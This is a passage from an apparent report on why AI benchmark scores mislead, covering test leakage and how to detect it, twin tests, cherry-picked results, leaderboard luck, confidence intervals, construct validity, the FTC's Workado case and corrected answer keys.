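Choosing the best-scoring version of a system can raise its score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests 20 such versions on the same 500 questions, and for any two versions, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions. The difference between two versions' scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points, so the chance error in each score has a standard deviation of about 1 point. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Without doing anything obviously wrong, the developer publishes a score that is about two points too high.

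Deliberate tuning can raise a score much more. A developer who reads every wrong answer and writes a new instruction for each may improve the system on these 500 questions but not on others. AutoMem's developer ran LoCoMo repeatedly while improving his program, so both effects could have raised his score. Searching the model's training data would not reveal either effect.

### Searching the training data

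The usual way to find leakage is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in a test question. Developers use the same method to clean their data before training. It can miss translated questions, which may share no words with the original, and reworded ones. For example, "A tank holds 40 liters and loses 5 liters an hour. How long until it is empty?" and "If 40 liters drain away at five an hour, when does the last drop leave?" have the same answer but never share more than two words in a row.

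The Soofi consortium now automatically compares its training data with all test questions instead of relying on labels. This check would have caught the GPQA questions before somebody reworded them. If the consortium compares only the wording, it could miss questions that were already reworded when it received them.

A search by meaning can find some of these. It turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and flags the closest pairs. *Soft contamination* ran this search on the public training data of a model called Olmo 3. It found questions with the same meaning for 76% of the test questions in CodeForces (competition programming problems) and for all of those in MBPP (short Python exercises). The search covered only about 1% of the text from the main stage of training and all the data from later fine-tuning. Olmo's developers had already cleaned the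 data in the standard way.

A search that matches by meaning can flag text that was not copied from the benchmark. MBPP, for example, asks for the kind of simple function that thousands of programmers have written without knowing of the test. Whether such a match counts as leakage or ordinary learning depends on what the score is supposed to show. The search also needs a cut-off for how similar two texts must be, and a looser cut-off will flag questions that merely share a topic.

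Marker strings are a simpler protection. The creator of a test puts a long random string into every file, and developers agree to drop any page that contains it from their training data. An auditor can also ask a model to complete the string. A model that succeeds has almost certainly seen a page containing the string, though that page might not have included any questions. The method fails when somebody copies or rewords the questions and leaves out the string. It also cannot protect questions taken from public sources. SWE-bench's files could carry a marker, but the original issues and fixes would remain on GitHub without one.

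### What models can recall

Few companies publish their training data, so auditors often have to question the model instead. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, testing GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, official fix and tests. It then had 15 turns to get the tested model to output what it had memorized about the task, and could vary the instructions, the question and the opening words of that model's reply. After each turn, an AI judge rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, and GPT-5 adapted its approach.

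GPT-5 had the solution, so its hints could have given it away. A second judge therefore checked every case rated as strong for hints that revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples chosen for publication.

All three models reproduced details of at least some tasks, but the published examples vary in strength. Gemini's is the most convincing. From the task ID alone, it gave the gist of the issue, the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. (In Gemini's version, the issue text already contains the corrected pattern. If that is accurate, an agent working on this task would not have needed its memory.)

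GPT-5.2 was given part of the issue's title, which says that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It replied with the two lines that the fix added, including a check for a missing password that was not in the hint, so it had very probably seen the fix. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username under another name, such as an email address. Its version would have turned away people who log in that way.

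The Claude example is weaker evidence. Claude quoted a comment and the lines below it word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library, but the fix deleted those lines. An agent working on the task receives them as part of the old code, and GPT-5 had already mentioned in its question that the fix changed them. The quotation shows that Claude had learned Astropy's code, but not that it had seen the solution.

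OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 tasks each model recalled, so the probe gives no estimate of e. The probe also lacks a control that uses issues newer than the model's training data. If the same 15 turns produced "memories" of those issues too, the memories would be coming from the hints. The closest substitute is a run of the same probe on SWE-bench Pro, which found fewer and milder cases and no complete fix.

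A model's failure to recall a test item is even weaker evidence that the item didn't leak. A developer can train a model not to recite its training data, and a model may benefit from having seen a solution that it can't reproduce.

The evidence that exposure raised scores comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had identified them as almost impossible to solve. In one, the tests require a new option named "edit_only", which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django may have added this option around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, so leakage on them added at most 6.2 points to the score. Exposure could have helped with ordinary tasks too, so the total effect could be larger.

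GPT-5.2 may have learned about the option from Django's release notes rather than from anything connected with SWE-bench. If so, it would still have learned about the option even if every copy of the test had been removed from the training data.

### New questions

A model's training text cannot include questions written after its *training cutoff*, the date at which that text ends. Aleithan and colleagues collected issues from November 2023 to August 2024, after the cutoffs of the models they tested, and left out any that contained their own solution.

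| System | Original SWE-bench | Newer issues |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o | 18.83% | 3.83% |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 12.47% | 0.55% |
| Simple retrieval with GPT-4 | 1.31% | 0.73% |
| Simple retrieval with GPT-3.5 | 0.17% | 0.55% |

The fall for the two strongest systems is far too large to be chance, even when measured from SWE-agent's corrected score of 3.97%. But the comparison doesn't show that the newer issues are equally hard, and removing issues with visible solutions would have lowered the scores anyway. The weakest systems fixed too few issues for their results to be interpreted. The percentages fit a set of about 550 issues, so 0.55% is three fixes, and the GPT-3.5 system did better on the newer issues. Training cutoffs can also be misleading, since a developer may add more recent data in a later stage of training.

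Another approach is to reword the old questions or change the numbers in them. A system that has memorized the original wording should do worse on the new version. This test would probably not have worked on Soofi S, which had learned from reworded questions. A clumsy rewording can also make a question harder for every system.

The most thorough approach is to write a *twin*, a new test as similar to the old one as possible. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a 1,205-problem twin of GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. People wrote each new problem without help from language models, after seeing three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved it independently, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. Only 1,419 of the 2,108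 new problems passed this check, and later checks removed another 214, mostly to match the size of GSM8k's answers.

GSM8k and GSM1k seem alike. When people saw four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. With so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from about 11% fewer to 26% more problems solved on GSM1k.

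Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the twin, and scores in the Phi and Mistral families fell at almost every model size. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both tests, but they may still have seen GSM8k. A model that can solve nearly all such problems gains little from remembering them, so g is small whatever e is. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not fall, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

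Memorization also seems to explain only part of the drop in scores. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's exact wording tended to have larger drops, but this accounted for only about 36% of the variation in how models ranked by size of drop. Tuning to the test could explain some of the rest. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k, which could be due to any of the routes except visible answers.

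If a twin closely imitates the old test, leaked questions from the old test might raise the score on both. When researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in a test, its score also rose on the half it had not seen, but not on related tests. The fall in score from the old test to a close twin might therefore understate the effect of leakage. A less similar test avoids this problem, but it may be harder or easier than the old one.

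### Allowing for harder questions

A reference system that has never seen the old test can show how much harder the new questions are. The figures here are invented, and each test has 1,000 questions.

| | Old test | New test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| System under audit | 86% | 76% | 10 points |
| Unexposed reference system | 80% | 74% | 6 points |

The reference's score fell by 6 points even though leakage had not raised it, so we can attribute 6 of the 10 points the audited system lost to harder questions. The other 4 points are the estimated effect of exposure, including any tuning to the old test.

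If the two systems get different verdicts on 20% of the questions in each test, the 4-point estimate has a standard error of about 2 points and a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 8. The estimate also assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both systems' scores by the same number of points. The extra difficulty may instead reduce both systems' odds of a right answer by the same proportion. The reference's odds fell by 29%, from 4:1 to about 2.8:1. The same reduction would take the audited system from 86% to 81.4%, a fall of 4.6 points, and leave 5.4 points to attribute to exposure.

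The reference should therefore be about as good as the audited system. A reference that scores 5% on the old test would drop only to 3.6% under the same reduction in odds, and an auditor might conclude that the new test is barely harder. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B as unexposed references, explaining that both came out before GSM8k. (GPT-NeoX-20B in fact came out in 2022, after GSM8k, but its training text is older.) They found little difference between the two tests, but neither model can solve many such problems. Finding a good enough reference will get harder, because models old enough to be safely unexposed tend to be much weaker than current ones.

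The Soofi S report gives scores on MBPP and on LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), a newer Python test whose makers tried to avoid leakage. LBPP is also harder by design, so it is not a proper reference for detecting leakage in MBPP.

| Model | MBPP | LBPP | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 22.4% | 44.3 points |
| Soofi S | 70.2% | 31.0% | 39.2 points |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 65.8% | 32.4% | 33.4 points |
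| Ministral 3 14B | 58.8% | 27.0% | 31.8 points |
| Olmo 3 32B | 62.8% | 32.1% | 30.7 points |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 67.5% | 38.1% | 29.4 points |

The 39-point fall doesn't show leakage in Soofi S, since every model in the table falls by at least 29 points. Its fall is 10 points larger than Nemotron's but 5 points smaller than Gemma's, so whether Soofi S looks suspicious depends on which model it is compared with. None of these models is a safe reference, because Olmo 3's training data contains a counterpart to every MBPP question and the other models' data may too. If exposure raised all six models' scores equally, comparing their falls would not reveal the leakage.

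### Does keeping a test private help?

A private test should at least stay out of the training data. Yet Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that private tests saturate about as much as public ones. A test is saturated when the best models score too much alike for it to rank them, close to the highest score that anyone has reached. The researchers took the scores of the best and fifth-best models on each of 60 tests, s₁ and s₅, and calculated

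saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

A value near 1 means that the test no longer distinguishes the leading systems. Twenty-nine of the 60 tests had a value of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent it.

However, only four of the 60 tests were private. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 93%. The result therefore gives us no reason to think that privacy helps, but it can't rule out a large benefit. It also covers only one point in time, so it doesn't directly show how fast either kind of test saturates.

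The saturation measure depends on a debatable choice. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error with the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, so that very large tests would not dominate. This treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had 32. If the top five models on such a test range from 87% to 90%, its saturation is 0.87, but it would be 0.01 with the real number of questions. Switching to the real numbers left only 18% of the tests in the same category, although their order changed little.

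Saturation doesn't show that a test has leaked, because models can saturate a private test by learning to do what it asks. A leaked test can also stay unsaturated if only some of the leading models saw it. Keeping a test private can keep its questions out of web text, but it doesn't prevent tuning if developers can submit version after version and see the scores. A private test also stops being entirely private when someone runs it on a company's model, because the questions have to go to the company's servers. Zhang and colleagues expected that companies would not train on GSM1k, but they held back a few finished problems in case one did.

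## How can a narrow or hand-picked set of questions mislead?

A score can mislead even if the questions are new to the system and every verdict is right, because the questions may differ from those users bring. In 2025, a US regulator brought a case against the company Workado over such a score.

### Workado's 98%

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company claimed on its website that the tool was 98.3% accurate and had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused the company of deceptive advertising. The FTC said in its press release that independent testing had found the tool to be only 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

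The FTC's *Complaint* shows that both figures have the same origin. Workado had neither built nor tested the model behind its tool. Two students in Norway had built it for a bachelor's thesis, training it on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They published the model with their own test results, so the tests were independent of Workado but not of the model's developers.

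| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 98.3% | Accuracy on academic text |
| 74.5% | Best accuracy on non-academic text, human and AI-written together |
| 53.2% | Share of AI-written non-academic texts that the model caught |

The fall from 98.3% to 74.5% comes from using different texts. The further fall to 53.2% comes from using a different measure, which leaves out the texts written by people. The press release is therefore wrong to call 53% an accuracy rate, and its comparison with a coin toss is unfair. If half the texts in the test were AI-written and both figures come from that test, the model recognized about 95.8% of the human texts (2 × 74.5 − 53.2), whereas a coin toss would have wrongly flagged half of them.

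*Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, the students' project description on Hugging Face, reports that the model was 98.2% accurate on research summaries and detected 99.7% of the AI-written ones. This implies that it correctly identified 96.7% of the human-written ones. Outside academic writing, the model still rarely labeled human writing as AI-written, but it missed almost half of the AI-written text.

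Even the 74.5% may not apply to Workado's customers. The project's other texts were introductions to Wikipedia articles and versions of them written by GPT-3. These are probably the non-academic texts in the complaint. Workado advertised its tool mainly for marketing copy, including copy written by GPT-4, Claude and Bard, but the complaint cites no test on such text.

The case ended in a settlement, so these remain allegations that Workado neither admitted nor denied. The FTC approved the final order 3–0 after a public comment period. The *Decision and Order*, issued on August 21, 2025, forbids Workado to make claims about how well its products detect AI content unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. This means evidence such as tests that qualified people conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The evidence must also be plentiful, good and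 recent enough to support the claim.

Workado must also keep the records that an expert would need to judge a test:

- the test plan, and the reasons for its methods and measures
- the test data, where it came from, and how much of it belongs to each class
- how Workado processed the test data, and how this differed from the processing of the training data
- the steps taken to keep training and test data apart
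- the reasons why the test data suits the expected uses
- the statistical analyses, including preliminary ones

Workado must keep the evidence for a claim, and any test or complaint that casts doubt on it, for five years after it last makes the claim. An auditor checking for selective reporting needs these records, because a company that keeps only its best result leaves nothing to compare it with.

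The order doesn't require Workado to publish any of this. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, although its definitions still refer to one. The FTC also declined requests from two advocacy groups to require third-party testing. The order covers only Workado's products for detecting AI content.

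### The same verdicts with a different mix

A score on a mixed test is an average over the kinds of question in it, weighted by how common each kind is:

score = sum of (share of each kind × accuracy on that kind)

The next table uses the two accuracies from the complaint. The shares are invented.

| Kind of text | Accuracy | Share of the test | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 98.3% | 90% | 10% |
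| Non-academic | 74.5% | 10% | 90% |

On this test the detector would score 0.9 × 98.3 + 0.1 × 74.5, or 95.9%. Reweighting the same verdicts to match the mix found in actual use gives 0.1 × 98.3 + 0.9 × 74.5, or 76.9%, which is 19 points lower.

The share of AI-written text matters in the same way. If the detector correctly identifies 95.8% of human-written texts and 53.2% of AI-written ones, its accuracy is 91.5% when a tenth of the texts are AI-written and 57.5% when nine tenths are. A seller could honestly report either figure, but neither would help a buyer who didn't know that share.

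Reweighting makes a score less certain when the test has few questions of the kind that gets more weight. If the test above contained 1,000 texts, only 100 would be non-academic. The standard error would rise from 0.6 points for the original score to 3.9 points for the reweighted score of 76.9%, giving a 95% interval of about 69% to 85%. Reweighting also assumes that each kind of question is as hard in the test as in use, and it cannot correct for kinds that the test leaves out, such as marketing copy in Workado's case.

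### A weak category behind a high average

The smaller a category is, the worse a system can do in it without lowering the average much. If a system scores S overall and a category makes up a share w of the questions, the system's accuracy in that category could be as low as

1 − (1 − S) / w

A system with an overall score of 95% could be right only half the time in a category with a tenth of the questions, and could fail every question in a category with a twentieth of them.

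In a real case from the Norwegian students' project, another detector, trained on both Wikipedia introductions and research summaries, had an F1 score of 0.993 on a mixed test of the two. It scored 0.997 on the Wikipedia texts alone but only 0.829 on the research summaries. The mixed score could be that high only if research summaries made up a very small part of the test, probably 2% or 3%. Someone who wanted to check academic writing could have chosen this detector for its 0.993, even though the detector trained only on research summaries did much better on them, with a score of 0.982.

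Giving every category equal weight makes a weak one more visible, but the score's precision then depends mostly on the smallest category. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, averaged the scores of five related models on GSM8k and on MMLU, a much larger test of general knowledge. GSM8k had 8.6% of the questions but accounted for about 91% of the average's sampling variance. Publishing the score and the number of questions for each category is usually better, because readers can then apply their own weights.

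### How much chance can move a score

A test is a sample of the questions somebody could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. If p is the score as a fraction and n the number of questions, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The Wilson interval works better for small tests. With z = 1.96, it is

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

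For a system that scores 90%, the two formulas give these intervals:

| Questions | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81.7% to 98.3% | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| 200 | 85.8% to 94.2% | 85.1% to 93.4% |
| 1,000 | 88.1% to 91.9% | 88.0% to 91.7% |

Halving the width of a score's confidence interval takes about four times as many questions. With 50 questions, a system that scores 90% could be one that is right less than 80% of the time.

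The usual formula shows no uncertainty for a perfect score. If a system answers all 50 questions correctly, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. The usual interval also tends to be too narrow for other scores. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of systems whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

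*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found a larger shortfall with 50 questions. An interval similar to the usual one contained the true value in 88% of simulated tests, compared with 95% for the Wilson interval. On data from real tests, the two rates were much closer, at 94% and 96%.

All these formulas treat the questions as independent. LoCoMo's 1,540 questions come from only ten conversations, and a system that misunderstands one conversation may get many of the questions about it wrong. If each conversation has m questions and the results within a conversation have correlation c, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)c). With 154 questions per conversation, a correlation of 0.02 doubles the standard error for a score of 75%, from 1.1 points to 2.2. A statistical correction can account for such clusters, but Bowyer and colleagues found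 that it also gives unreliable intervals when there are few questions.

A narrow confidence interval applies only to the kind of questions tested. The students tested their academic detectors on 3,000 research summaries, which gives the 98.3% accuracy a 95% interval of 97.8% to 98.7%. Accuracy on non-academic text was more than 20 points lower.

### Reporting the best of several results

Chance distorts scores more when a developer can choose which result to publish. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time in each of ten subject areas, and the developer tests it with 50 questions in each. The ten scores will differ only by luck, but the highest will average 88.3%, and there is a two-in-three chance that at least one is 88% or more. A developer who advertises the highest score will overstate the system's accuracy in that area by about eight points on average. With 1,000 questions in each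 area, the overstatement would be about two points.

When k results differ only by chance, the best generally exceeds their average by a multiple of their standard deviation. If chance affects each result independently, that multiple is 0.56 for two results, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

A system's score varies less between repeated runs on the same questions than between different sets of questions, because the system answers many of the questions the same way each time. Suppose a system gets the same result every time on 400 of 500 questions and is right half the time on the other 100. Its score then has a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs, so publishing the best of five runs adds about 1.2 points on average.

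The same thing can happen without intent to mislead, as it did with the two easy conversations behind AutoMem's headline score. The choice of test settings can also change which model comes first. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) compared 12 models under several reasonable configurations of the same tests, which differed in details such as the order of the answer options. Four models could come first depending on the configuration, although two of them led under only one configuration each, one by a single question and the other by three.

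Developers often have good reasons to choose among versions, and the best-scoring one may really be better. The problem arises when they use the same score both to choose a version and to advertise it. Testing the chosen version once on new questions removes the part of its lead that came from luck.

### Selection on leaderboards

A leaderboard overstates its top score even when nobody hides anything, because the first-place system is more likely than the others to have been lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated by how much. They drew random samples of questions from each test, ranked the systems again on every sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. They adjusted the average excess for the smaller size of the samples and subtracted it from the published top score.

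| Test | Questions | Top score | Corrected | Systems in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 of 173 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 of 63 |
| τ²-bench, airline tasks | 50 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 of 7 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 of 81 |

The leading group contains the systems that the test cannot clearly separate from the first-place system. It had more than one member on 12 of the 14 tests. The correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest corrections were on the tests with 50 questions.

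Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking systems on half of each test's questions and scoring them on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.4 points on average before the correction and by 0.7 after it. In simulations modeled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the correction reduced the overstatement from 1.4 points to 0.2.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of these rises were smaller than the 0.9 points that Xu and colleagues attribute to luck. This is a good reason to ignore many announcements of new records. But the leading agents lost far more, 14.6 points on average, when SWE-ABS made the tests stricter. The correction for luck also leaves out leakage, tuning and hidden results, so the full overstatement could be larger.

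Hidden results are harder to study, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only the one they preferred. They identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable, but a company allowed to keep the better score would have moved up the table without having a better model. With that margin, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so part of any gain from choosing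 among them would have been real.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena, but their experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their being fair to rivals. Their simulations are less useful, because the researchers report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

Outsiders can still work out how many hidden versions would make a published lead unconvincing. Yang and Chen do this for a company that privately tests several versions and submits the best. The number depends on how alike the versions are, because similar versions tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so the best of them is less likely to score high by luck. In their examples, 27 related versions increase the lead needed to be convincing by the same amount as between 5 and 19 unrelated ones would.

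They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six tests. Of the 394 leads that one model held over the next, 391 were too small to be convincing even if nobody had hidden anything. A list of 395 models is bound to have small gaps between neighbors, and models far apart on it may still differ clearly. Of the remaining three leads, the third-ranked model's would stop being convincing if its developer had privately tested just three versions.

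### When a test measures something else

A test may also measure something other than its name suggests. *Construct validity* is how well a score supports claims about the ability or quality the test is named after.

LongMemEval, on which AutoMem also reported scores, is meant to test long-term memory. Each question comes with a long history of conversations that contains the answer (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The conversations arrive one at a time and the question comes only at the end, so a system with a real memory has to decide what to store before it knows what it will need.

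In the shorter version, LongMemEval-S, the history for each question is about 115,000 tokens long (tokens are words or parts of words). This fits into the input of current models, and it also fitted into that of the models Wu and colleagues tested, some of which received the whole history at once. A system can therefore take the test without remembering anything, by rereading the whole history for each question. Its score then measures how well a model finds facts in a long text.

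A model can still answer wrongly when the whole history fits in its context window. The models that Wu and colleagues tested did 30% to 60% worse with the full history than with only the conversations that contained the answer. LongMemEval-S is therefore still a real test, since memory software that picks out the right passages could help a model that reads long texts badly. But as models get better at reading long texts, a high score becomes weaker evidence of a good memory.

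The same study also found that rereading past conversations can produce more accurate answers than using a memory system. On a much easier set with shorter histories, GPT-4o was right 92% of the time when it read the conversations directly, while ChatGPT, using the same model and its own memory feature, was right 58% of the time. Rereading also scored higher than Mem0's software on LoCoMo.

The simplest check is to give the same model the full history and publish its score next to the memory system's. If the two scores are about equal, the memory system may still be worth buying because the model has to read far less text, but its score doesn't show that it remembers anything the model couldn't have found by reading the history. The longer version, LongMemEval-M, has about 1.5 million tokens per question, 13 times as many as the shorter one, so rereading the history is much more expensive,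 and impossible for models with a smaller input limit.

Comparing many tests can also show that a test's name is misleading. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of 53 models on 56 tests. If two tests measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked the models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. A better score may therefore only mean that a new model reasons better, but companies often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

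However, the other bias tests are an unreliable standard of comparison. Desai and colleagues found that safety tests with the same stated subject often rank models quite differently, perhaps because "bias" covers several separate problems. Tests of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked models as similarly as tests of the same ability did. The result for BBQ is a good reason to examine its questions more closely, but it doesn't prove that they fail to measure bias.

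*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the makers of 445 language model tests justify them. The tests come from six leading conferences and were published up to 2024, and 29 experts took part in the review.

| What the reviewers found | Share |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the test measures | 78.2% |
| That definition is contested (of the papers that give one) | 47.8% |
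| The paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The test draws at least some of its questions at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| The paper uses error margins or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is a generous count, because it includes papers whose authors merely argue that their design reflects what users want. Fewer than one test in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% used only data that was easy to get. These percentages depend somewhat on who read the papers, since two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The review also leaves out tests that companies write for their own products and never submit to a conference.

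## When does a corrected score rise?

Most of the faults described so far make a score too high, but a wrong answer key or an overly strict grader usually makes it too low, because right answers count as wrong. For instance, AutoMem's date-matching code rejected at least 44 right answers to questions about time. Fixing such a fault raises the score, so the gap is negative.

Suppose a share k of the key's entries is wrong and the system's true score is t. If the questions ask for a number or a free answer, a system's mistake will almost never match the key's mistake by chance, so

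score ≈ t × (1 − k)

With a true score of 80% and 10% of the key wrong, the system scores 72%. On a multiple-choice test with c options, a wrong answer sometimes matches the wrong entry by luck, and the expected score is

score = t × (1 − k) + (1 − t) × k / (c − 1)

With four options, this gives 72.7%. The score is below t whenever t is above 1/c, so a faulty key lowers the score of any system that does better than guessing. This holds only if the system's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the key.

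A system's errors can be related to the errors in the test labels if the system learned from data with the same mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong in RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents that models sort into categories. Correcting the labels raised accuracy in the audit's experiments, but it could not raise the score of a model that gets 98.8% on the original labels. If the test documents have the same error rate as the whole collection, such a model must be reproducing most of the wrong labels, and at most 90.7% of its answers are right.

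GPT-5.5's score rose when the answer key was corrected in a test where models choose which meaning a word has in a sentence. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that the model gained 190 right answers and lost five on the 211 questions whose key had changed. A model that had memorized the old key would have lost far more.

An overly strict grader can lower a score even when the answer key is right. In *Auditable by Construction*, Lunyakin (2026) compared four systems for looking up evidence to answer questions about company finances. When an answer had to match the key's text or number, all four systems scored between 10% and 12%. A language model then reviewed a sample of 30 answers from each system and accepted between 23% and 30%. The samples are small, and part of the rise may come from lenient grading, since no expert checked the model's judgments.

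### FrontierMath's revision

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software checks that answer against the key. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI, which maintains the test, released a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, the hardest part, reportedly rose from 35% to 73%.

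Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists repairs and removals separately:

| Part of the test | Problems before | Repaired | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported that an AI-assisted review was flagging fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final 42% may be higher because it includes less serious errors, or because the human reviewers found more.

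Two of the Tier 4 problems are public and don't count towards the score, which leaves 48 scored problems in the old version and 41 in the new one. The reported percentages correspond to 17 and 30 correct answers. The next table shows the most that each change could have contributed.

| Step | Right | Scored problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 17 | 48 | 35.4% |
| Remove seven problems, all of which GPT-5.5 had failed | 17 | 41 | 41.5% |
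| Repair 12 problems, all of which it had failed and now solves | 29 | 41 | 70.7% |
| Reported new score | 30 | 41 | 73.2% |

Removing problems therefore added at most 6 points, and repairing them at most 29. Even if both effects were that large, GPT-5.5 must also have solved at least one unchanged problem. The true number is probably higher, since the model probably didn't solve every repaired problem. A new run can produce different answers to the same questions, and the two reported scores may come from different model settings, but the prompt and the limit on how much text a model may process are the same for both versions.

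Removing the seven problems could also have lowered the score if GPT-5.5's answers had matched the key on some of them. That is less likely, because a right answer rarely matches a faulty key. Removing a problem also changes the set of questions, while repairing it keeps its topic in the test.

Some benchmark errors can be fixed by regrading old answers, but others require models to answer again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes one of each from January 2026. The grader was at fault in one problem, so Epoch AI regraded the old answers and found that five model versions had been right. The other problem had an error in the question itself. Epoch AI corrected it and gave it again to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro was right on both problems, which together were worth 4.2 points. Models below 10% weren't given the corrected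 question, so their scores couldn't rise from it.

A model can be marked wrong for correctly answering a faulty question. One public problem, as printed, differed from the one Epoch AI meant to ask, and several models had correctly solved the printed version.

Leakage could also explain a high score, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 old Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* shows no sign of leakage for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not.

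### MedCalc-Bench

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's case and calculate a medical score, such as stroke risk. It covers 55 calculators. To make the answer key, its developers had GPT-4 extract the facts from each case and used their own code to calculate the result. A model's numerical answer counts as right if it is within 5% of the key.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to recalculate the answers to the 1,047 test questions without seeing the key. The model worked on each question five times, and the researchers kept an answer only if the runs largely agreed. This produced 887 new labels, 286 of which conflicted with the old ones. Three physicians then worked out the answers for 50 of the conflicting cases. They agreed with the old label in 10 cases (20%) and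 with the new one in 37 (74%).

Ye and colleagues picked cases where the old and new labels differed greatly, so that the physicians would spend their time where it mattered most. The 20% therefore doesn't mean that four fifths of the whole key is wrong. If the same rates hold for all 286 disputed labels and the other 761 are right, about 22% of the old key is wrong.

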